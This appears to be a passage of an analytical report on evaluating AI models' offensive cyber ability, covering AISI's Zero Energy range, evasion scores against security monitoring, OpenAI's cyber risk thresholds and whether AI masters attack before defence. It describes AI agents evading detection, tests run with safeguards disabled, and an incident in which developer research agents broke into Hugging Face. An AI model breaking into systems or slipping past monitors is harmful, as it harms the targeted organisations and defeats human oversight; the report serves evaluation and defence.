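| Range | Simulated target | Planted route | Defences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company network | Yes | Weak or none | Newer Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
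| Cooling Tower | Industrial control systems | Yes | Weak or none | Newer Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Research company's network | No | Automated protection, no security team | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50, the figures that headlines used. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, also reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

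AISI's caveats affect the result in different ways:

- **No security team.** Nobody, human or AI, investigated alerts or responded to them.
- **Safeguards off.** AISI disabled the protections that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.
- **Weaker protection than intended.** AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly on machines simulated inside other simulated machines. The network also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
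- **A head start.** A router misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems without first taking over the machines on the network's edge. AISI says this amounted to starting from "a position of assumed compromise", though the models still had no login credentials.
- **A small, tidy network.** The range had no cloud services, real users or old systems left running. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

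The head start matters less for comparing Zero Energy with the earlier ranges, where AISI had deliberately given models a foothold, than for any claim that the models could break in from outside.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, so the easier conditions alone don't explain the two Astra models' success. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Still, the change from no successes to 23 in 23 completed runs is strong evidence of a jump in ability. There is weaker evidence that these models can defeat a well-protected network, because AISI had to leave out some of the protection.

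The word "hardened" also covers quite different targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September the model succeeded on 39% of Hard challenges against real, current software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target. This is compatible with AISI's result, because a network can be hardened by ordinary standards and still have more openings than the best-protected individual products.

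### What a security team would change

AISI says that a real attacker would have to avoid or outpace any security team monitoring and responding. On a range without defenders, an attacker earns no credit for stealth or speed, although GPT-6.2 Astra finished in roughly a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed.

A simple model shows how much the speed could matter. Suppose that defenders have the same chance in every hour of detecting and removing an intruder, and that they take τ hours to do so on average. The chance that an attack lasting t hours finishes first is then:

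P = e^(−t/τ)

The table applies this to the two models' median times. The defenders' speeds are invented.

| Average time to detect and remove the intruder | GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) | GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No defenders, as tested | 100% | 100% |
| 1 week | 91% | 78% |
| 1 day | 53% | 17% |
| 8 hours | 15% | 0.5% |

Both models succeeded in every attempt on the range, but against defenders who take a day to respond, the newer one would succeed about three times as often. A slow team would barely reduce either model's success rate. Running times also depend on how fast the developer's computers process tokens, so a model could become more dangerous to a monitored network without getting better at hacking.

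The calculation is crude. The chance of detection probably rises as an intruder touches more systems, and a model that knew it was being watched might work more slowly to stay hidden. It might also be able to recover after losing an account, but none of the 23 successful runs tested this because nobody removed any of the models' access.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, interprets the results cautiously in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today and are not "evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team". According to Diario TI, he thinks such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

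Help Net Security reports his warning that the latest models may well be able to break into a fraction of British company networks without human help, judging by the security practices his agency usually sees. He also expects openly downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027, and he advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### What evasion scores can stand in for

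Testers could try to avoid the expense of live defenders by testing separately whether a model can escape detection. Irregular did this in its Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 narrowly defined tasks.

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Attack scores reached the maximum while evasion barely changed. This is the best available evidence that tests without defenders overstate how quickly AI is becoming dangerous to monitored organisations. But it covers only two models and a few challenges, so it could easily miss a moderate improvement in evasion.

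The 52% also averages evasion tasks with very different results, so it doesn't mean the model has an even chance of hiding on any given occasion. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. Since it never failed in the other two areas, both of the challenges it never solved must have been evasion tasks. If every challenge counts equally, there must be at least five evasion tasks for the average to reach 52%. If there were five, the model succeeded in about 87% of its attempts on the other three. If there were eight, it succeeded in about 69% of its attempts on the other six. It may therefore hide fairly reliably from some kinds of detection and never from others, but the average doesn't show which kinds, and a security team would want to know.

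Evasion may have stalled because agents get little feedback on it. An agent can see whether an exploit worked, but it usually can't see the alerts on an analyst's screen. This would fit the finding that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. Developers may also train models less on evasion.

An evasion score can't replace a test against a security team, because an intruder's success also depends on how well the team triages alerts and acts on them. Suppose that an intrusion gives defenders ten chances to notice it and that the model gets past each one 52% of the time. If the team follows up every alert, the intruder gets through all ten about once in 700 attempts. If the team follows up one alert in ten, the intruder gets through 61% of the time. (The chance is (1 − 0.48r)^10, where r is the share of alerts that the team follows up. Ten is an invented number, and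 the formula treats the chances as independent.)

Evasion scores are useful as a rough indication of how many alerts an attack would raise. They can also serve as a warning sign. If a later model scored 90% on evasion, organisations that rely on monitoring would have reason to treat results from undefended ranges as much more relevant to their own systems.

### Networks that nobody watches

Many real targets are easier than the simulations. Haigh notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. Real companies have staff who reuse passwords, forgotten servers and systems too old to update, and some have nobody checking the logs at night. A range without a security team is a more realistic model of these companies.

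The router fault supports the same point. AISI's review missed it, even though specialists had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Ordinary companies change their networks constantly and rarely get such scrutiny, so they probably have more such mistakes. Although the fault makes Zero Energy a poorer test of its intended design, it does not clearly make it a less realistic imitation of a company.

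RAND's June 2026 re-test strengthens the worry about neglected systems. In an earlier study, Sperisen and colleagues gave novices and more technical users up to eight hours to attempt CTF challenges with leading chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots produced no statistically significant improvement, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only to deal with stalled processes.

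Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is a reasonable inference, but the re-test included no novices. It also used newer models and replaced a chatbot that only gave advice with an agent that could run commands itself. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from each change, though the distinction doesn't matter to a company with an unpatched server on the internet.

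In the re-test, one AI model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which shows how a passive target can distort a measurement. The researchers conclude that agents may quickly exploit systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. The episode also gives testers a reason to reset the target between runs.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports. Its main reasons are that better agent software, bigger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, and that the models did original security research of a kind AISI had not seen in its ranges before. These reasons are convincing for what the models can do when nobody interferes, but the 100% success rate may not be a floor for attacks on monitored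 networks, where defenders' response could lower it.

Results from attack tests without active defenders apply most directly to organisations that would not notice an intruder for days. Even for these organisations, the tests leave out a step, because they start the attacker inside the network, while a real attacker must first get in.

### What adding defenders would cost

Human defenders would cost much more than the models. Multiplying the median times by the number of successful runs gives about 650 hours of attacks by the two Astra models, at a token cost of roughly $7,000. One analyst watching each run at an assumed $100 an hour would cost about $65,000. A fair test would need even more hours because analysts who know an attack is coming will look harder than usual, so testers would have to include periods with no attack.

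A test with active defenders would also need harmless activity on the network. The Zero Energy range has no real users, so an analyst could treat almost any unexpected login as hostile. Simulated staff who log in, open files and forget their passwords would make the defenders' job realistic, but they would add to the work of building the range, which already took five months without them.

Building good ranges takes skilled people as well as money. Ghanem said in 2025 that few exist partly because those people are busy defending real systems, which he thought was probably a good thing. Ranges made for training people are plentiful, but he considered many of them too narrow because they steer the player towards one weakness.

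AI defenders would be cheaper, but few benchmarks measure how good they are. If a defensive agent dismissed real alerts as often as the common designs in ALERT-BENCH do, beating it would show little about the attacking model's ability. The shortage of defensive tests therefore limits what attack tests can establish.

An easier first step would be to replay the logs of completed attacks to analysts or triage agents, mixed with harmless activity, and record when they first raise an alarm. Each attack run would then also serve as a defensive test and supply some of the fresh intrusion data that defensive benchmarks need. Ghanem expected AISI's ranges to help with this, since studying an agent's actions also teaches defenders how to detect them. However, a replay can't show how the attacker would react to a defender's response, and models that had no reason to avoid detection may have left unusually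 obvious traces.

In May, AISI said it was adding active cyber defences to its evaluations. The range it reported on in December had automated protection but no security team. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the next version will strengthen the network's isolation and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This should make it possible to test breaking in separately from moving around afterwards. AISI also plans to test models from other developers. None of these changes would put a defender on the network.

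Hack The Box, whose platform hosted the contests by Balassone and colleagues, sells a range that it says contains thousands of offensive and defensive targets. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports the company's claim that customers can evaluate AI agents and human operators side by side. The announcement includes no results for AI attackers against a working security team. A commercial range could still supply much of the infrastructure for such a test if an independent tester chose the defenders and published how they performed.

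## Forecasting which threshold AI crosses first

People who expect AI to master attack before defence are comparing when a model becomes good enough at breaking into computers with when one becomes good enough at protecting them. OpenAI has a written definition of "good enough" for attack and has announced when its models met it, but forecasters have to assemble a definition for defence themselves.

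### The official thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two levels for cybersecurity.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or by making "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatic | Put strong safeguards in place before release |
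| Critical | It can build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved, or "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when told only the broad aim | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. By 7 August 2026, when OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it had rated models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High and could not rule out that the unreleased Astra was Critical. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model. The step from High to Critical therefore took at most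 nine months. GPT-6 Cyber, the version for vetted security professionals, got the same rating in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

OpenAI defines its cybersecurity category as help with both defence and offence, but both of the category's levels describe only attack. This is because OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, and skill at alert triage could not. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls the category "Cyber offense". The lack of defensive levels still matters because OpenAI has said it worries that a High model may upset the balance between attack and defence, and attack thresholds alone are not enough to judge that balance.

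Two features of the levels make an early crossing more likely. First, a model needs to meet only one of the alternatives in each level. OpenAI's plain-language account of Astra's rating, that the model can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, matches the first half of the Critical definition. Second, OpenAI began acting on Critical when it could not rule the level out, four weeks before it said that Astra had met it. That is sensible when the danger is a new weapon, but a security team deciding whether to let a model close alerts would want evidence that it can do the job. Offensive capability could therefore appear to cross its threshold first even if the evidence for defensive capability were equally strong.

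The levels contain no scores either. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports ExploitGym scores of 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated High, and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical. OpenAI set the boundary between them using both test results and expert assessments. That boundary may also change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's description of Critical in November still matched the 2025 wording, so the dates so far are comparable.

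The closest equivalents at other developers are also about attack. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that significantly help with high-impact cyberattacks, while Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold. Both companies revise these documents often.

### What a defence threshold might look like

One way to get a matching threshold is to rewrite OpenAI's conditions from the defender's side. The right-hand column below is invented.

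| OpenAI's condition, in short | A defensive counterpart |
|---|---|
| High: automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Automate detection, investigation and response at a reasonably well-run organisation |
| High: automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter | Automate finding and repairing them |
| Critical: build zero-day exploits for many hardened systems unaided | Find and fix such flaws in many hardened systems unaided, before anyone exploits them |
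| Critical: carry out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction | Detect and stop new kinds of attack from a broad instruction |

AI seems closest to the repair version of High. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that, in a review of 27 software projects by two European Union security agencies, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 AI-reported issues they assessed. But OpenAI's wording requires a model to remove bottlenecks, and repair still has one. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo* (2026) reports 1,995 findings in 68 projects by 25 October. The programme had produced patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 466. Trail of Bits also found 21 regressions, mostly broken functions, in more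 than 130 merged changes. These counts don't separate delays caused by the models from delays caused by the people who check their work.

Whether AI has crossed the threshold for security operations centres depends on how strictly the threshold is defined. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in August 2026 that AI was triaging almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a human got involved. He explains in *The Defender's Window* that people remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest impact. If the threshold is that a major company trusts AI with the first look at its alerts, AI had crossed it about a month before OpenAI declared Astra Critical. If the threshold is running detection and response without people, OpenAI hadn't crossed it. Brockman gives no error rate, so his account shows that OpenAI uses AI for triage but not how well it works. He advises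 other organisations not to start with an autonomous centre, but to let an agent first review old alerts with read-only access, then triage live ones, and only then close narrowly defined false alarms.

Simbian's threat-hunting test has a numerical pass mark, which no model met in April. But the mark is one vendor's, it doesn't account for false alarms, and meeting it triggers no safeguard or decision, so it is a poor counterpart to the Critical level.

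A forecaster can therefore make either side come first by choosing the definitions. Defence is roughly level with attack if its threshold is loosely defined first-look triage, but well behind if the threshold is running a security operations centre unaided.

### What the forecasts say about order

The best-known claim about timing is OpenAI's "defender's window". *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (OpenAI, 21 October 2026) describes a limited opportunity to give defenders advanced AI before strong attack capabilities become widely available. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* says AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months".

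The predicted window for defenders depends more on access to models than on skill. In OpenAI's account, a few companies have models that can attack well and give vetted defenders access first, and attackers catch up when open-weight models reach the same level. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* claims that defenders have a structural advantage because they can let agents read their own source code and can use better models than attackers have. A chart on the same page shows defensive capability staying flat until organisations adopt continuous AI defence, then rising to the frontier. OpenAI labels the curves as illustrative, neither measurements nor a forecast.

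Brockman's essay cites no benchmark for offense or defense. Its main evidence is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's research agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by combining unknown flaws with leaked login details. It also describes OpenAI's defensive work and a test on Brockman's personal website, where an agent found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. This is reasonable evidence that attack agents are dangerous and that AI can fix issues on a small site, but weak evidence about how quickly a hospital could use AI to protect itself.

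That speed determines whether the window is useful. If open-weight models lag by L months and an organisation needs d months to get access, search its systems and install the fixes, it has L − d months to spare. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated L at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In June, Figueiredo (2026) quoted Andrew Strait, a senior official there, as saying 5 to 7 months. By the July estimate, an organisation that needs five months could finish anywhere from two months early to one month late.

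The NCSC uses the same lag to forecast that openly available models will match Astra during 2027. Help Net Security quotes the agency's Peter Haigh as putting the lag at 4–6 months. Astra was released on 3 September 2026, so a lag of that length would end between early January and early March 2027. The forecast would be wrong only if the lag were under four months or over sixteen, so it looks fairly likely to hold.

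The forecast is based entirely on attack tests. The institute compared models on short attack tasks and simulated networks before Astra existed. Open-weight developers might take longer to reproduce a jump as large as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the institute's hardest range. The forecast also leaves out what defenders gain when open-weight models improve. If open-weight models lagged less on defensive tasks, cheap local models could help small organisations before Astra-level attackers reached them. Measuring that lag would only require running the same models on defensive tests.

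The NCSC's broader assessments don't forecast the order in which AI will cross thresholds. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, so it doesn't depend on benchmarks alone. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools would give more groups the ability to break in, but this judgment concerns threats rather than when AI will reach a given skill.

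In December 2025, OpenAI forecast that its models might soon reach the High threshold, based on their rapid gains on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The forecast turned out to be right. AISI is more cautious about its own trend line and says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

Expert panels could also forecast the order, but someone has to be able to settle the question afterwards. OpenAI's announcement settles when its first model reached Critical, but a question about when AI could cover a night shift in a security operations centre needs an agreed test, a pass mark and somebody committed to running it. Without these, forecasters who agree completely about the technology could still give dates years apart.

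### How uneven testing distorts the order

#### A skill nobody tests for

The recorded date of a crossing is the later of two dates: when AI gained the ability, and when somebody first tested for it.

recorded date = max(true date, date of first test)

Suppose AI matched a competent analyst at triage in March 2026 and a competent exploit writer in June. Good exploitation tests already existed, but the first good triage test appeared in September. The record would show attack crossing in June and defence in September, although defence was really three months ahead. (These dates are invented.)

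Practical use can reveal a skill before a benchmark does, as Brockman's account of triage suggests, but companies seldom publish enough detail to show when the skill emerged. Even extensive testing of offensive skills can detect a threshold crossing too late. Brockman says the Hugging Face incident showed that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world.

#### A new test and old models

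Running the September triage test on models released since 2025 could show when AI crossed the threshold. If the test were run only on current models and three passed, the results would show only that the crossing came in September or earlier, but readers would probably remember September as the date.

In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber, or 38%. By November the set had grown to 288, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of them, or 31%. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* also reports that Astra solved 96 challenges in the larger set, or 33%, so comparing the models on the same set reduces the gap from seven percentage points to two.

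Rerunning tests can be difficult because developers withdraw old models and can change a hosted model without changing its name. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview was noticeably better at attack than the one it first tested, and noted that large gains don't always require a new release, so testers should record the version as well as the name.

Running an old model with new agent software shows what the model could have done with tools that didn't exist when it was released. The model's release date is the right date for its underlying ability, but too early for the practical danger or benefit, because nobody had those tools yet. A comparison can use either the model's release date or the software's, as long as it uses the same one for attack and defence.

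#### More tests, more chances

Even if all the tests exist and every model has taken them, the side with more tests will tend to record the earlier first crossing. Suppose that AI reaches the same level of real ability in attack and defence on the same day, and that every benchmark has a pass mark meant to represent that level. No pass mark is perfect, so models pass some benchmarks too early and others too late. Let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 6 months. The expected date of the first pass among n benchmarks is then:

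E[first] = μ − c_n × σ × √(1 − ρ)

Here μ is the true date and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two benchmarks. The factor c_n is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws and 1.54 for ten.

| Benchmarks on one side | First pass if errors are independent | First pass if errors have a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | On time |
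| 2 | 3.4 months early | 1.7 months early |
| 5 | 7.0 months early | 3.5 months early |
| 10 | 9.2 months early | 4.6 months early |

Even when the true gap is zero, having ten attack benchmarks and two defensive ones would make attack seem to come first by about 6 months if the errors were independent, and by about 3 months if they had a correlation of 0.75. Correlation shrinks the false gap because shared errors move every date together, so the extra attack benchmarks make less difference.

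If the standard deviation is about 6 months, the real figure is probably closer to 3 months than to 6, because attack benchmarks overlap so much. That standard deviation is an assumption, but tests do disagree by months, as AISI's did on how far open-weight models lag.

A model is also more likely to pass an attack benchmark first, because ten of the twelve benchmarks test attack. If the errors are independent, each benchmark is equally likely to be the first that a model passes, so an attack benchmark comes first ten times out of twelve. That remains true if all twelve also share some error equally. If the attack benchmarks share one error and the defense benchmarks share another, an attack benchmark comes first about two times in three.

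The bias reverses if a crossing requires a model to pass every test. Ten tests would then make the crossing appear 9.2 months late on average. People may well use different rules for attack and defence. A developer worried about danger might react to the first alarming attack result, while a company buying a defensive tool might want it to pass every test. With ten attack benchmarks and two defensive ones, attack would appear 9.2 months early under the first-pass rule and defence 3.4 months late under the every-test rule, so equal abilities would appear more than a year apart.

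Comparing the two sides' median dates removes the bias in this example, because the median is right on average for any number of benchmarks. To compare first crossings instead, a forecaster can take the earlier date in each of the 45 possible pairs among the ten attack benchmarks and average those dates. This average has the same expected error as the first crossing from two defensive benchmarks. With only two defensive benchmarks, chance would still affect the comparison a great deal.

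### The case that attack did come first

The gap between attack and defence may be real, even though uneven testing can create a false one. One reason to think attack came first is that useful attacks need less reliability. If a model has the same success rate on attack and defence tasks of the same length, an attacker can use it once it succeeds half the time, while a security team might want 90% before leaving it unsupervised. On the success curve used for time horizons, with steepness a = 1, the 90% horizon is one ninth as long as the 50% horizon. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the defensive use would arrive about 15 months later. With a steeper curve (a = 2), the delay would be half as long.

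That gap would be real even though the underlying skill was equal. But it depends on treating defence as a single decision, and a defender often gets several chances. If an intrusion leaves ten independent traces and a model notices each one half the time, it misses all ten in only about one in a thousand intrusions. The 90% requirement fits decisions that cannot be repeated, such as closing an alert for good, better than noticing an intruder at all.

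Human limits also favour attackers. Fernholz writes in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that the AI companies' models can feel to defenders like a mountain of new work that outstrips their resources. The backlog at Patch the Planet fits this description. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and even after a project accepts a patch, users aren't protected until they install it. This argument is about AI's effects, though, and would hold even if AI were equally good at exploiting and repairing flaws.

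The strongest evidence comes from successful attacks rather than benchmark dates. The Hugging Face break-in compromised a real company's systems. The Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which is far too consistent to be a lucky pass on one test among many. RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at certain kinds of penetration testing in live enterprise environments. These results still hold after correcting for the number of attack tests.

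Offensive benchmarks show that AI can attack well, but not that it learned to attack before it learned to defend. AI might have passed a matching test of defence earlier, later or not at all. The Hugging Face break-in is one incident, caused by a leading developer's own agents.

Where researchers have paired the tasks, which threshold AI crosses first depends on the task. In BountyBench, OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents did much better at repairing flaws than at exploiting the same ones, so repair probably came first when somebody had already described the flaw. This result also holds after the correction, because the same agents attempted both tasks on the same 40 flaws. Every model failed Simbian's test of hunting for intruders without a question to guide them, which is some evidence that defence was behind on that task in April 2026. But the study had no attack task of matching difficulty,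 and the test came months before Astra.

Short gaps between announced or recorded crossings don't reliably show which threshold AI crossed first. If attack appears to lead by three to six months and has five times as many benchmarks as defense, the number of tests could explain the whole lead. A two-year lead would be much harder to explain that way. For work with logs, the existing record can't distinguish between these cases, because there are too few defensive tests and too few older models have been run on each. I think attack probably did come first for long, unsupervised operations, mainly because defensive work needs more reliability and gives agents less feedback, but I wouldn't estimate the lead in months.

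### Designs for a fair comparison

A fair test would start by pairing offensive and defensive tasks. BountyBench already does this for software, using the same flaw for an exploit task and a repair task. For networks, testers could build both tasks from one intrusion. The attacker might have to get from an office laptop to the file server without help, while the defender would have to spot that movement in the network's logs and stop it before the intruder reaches the server. The agent software, budget and amount of background activity should be the same for both, and the defender should lose marks for cutting off innocent staff.

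Pairing attack and defence tasks doesn't make their pass marks equally hard, but common human baselines could. Evaluators would give penetration testers the attack task and experienced analysts the defence task, with the same time limit. AI would cross either threshold when it matched the median professional in that job. This gives "good enough" the same meaning on both sides, which a score of 50% on each test would not. AISI, which uses such baselines for some of its attack tasks, considers them a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. It also warns that other experts might be faster or slower, so a baseline from three or four people would be unreliable. The penetration testers might also be better at their job than the analysts are at theirs, so evaluators should at least match the two groups for years of experience.

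A human baseline for both the attack and defence halves of a test would let forecasters answer paired questions that can be resolved. For example, they could estimate when an AI agent will first match the median penetration tester on the attack half, and when one will first match the median analyst on the defence half. The organisers would have to name the test, its budget and the person running it before collecting forecasts, and use the same standard of proof for both questions.

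Testers should then run every new test, offensive or defensive, on a fixed panel of older models with the same token limit. Open-weight models suit the panel best because anyone can store a copy that the developer cannot withdraw or alter. They trail closed models by some months, so their results would show when open models crossed each threshold but give only a latest possible date for the frontier. Testers should add old closed models where developers still offer them. They should also choose the rule for a crossing, such as the median across tests, before they see any results.

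Outcome measures do not rely on benchmarks. *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2025) discusses a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that sorts security statistics into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Healey advises following trends over time and starting with figures that organisations such as Verizon, Mandiant, IBM and the FBI already publish. In July 2025, he and Jain found substantial improvement in measures of threats and software vulnerabilities, but not in the harm that attacks cause. They also suggest that raising attackers' costs may leave fewer attackers but more dangerous ones.

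Outcome statistics, such as losses and the time to detect an intruder, reflect both attack and defence, which no solo benchmark does. If AI helped attackers first, exploited vulnerabilities and losses should rise before detection time falls. But outcomes arrive late, depend on what victims report and have many causes besides AI, so they could serve as a check on paired tests but could not date a crossing. Healey and Jain's next phase is a fuller catalogue of indicators, with security companies reporting statistics as time series. The time organisations take to install a fix would be a useful indicator, since Haigh now advises them to patch within hours rather than days.
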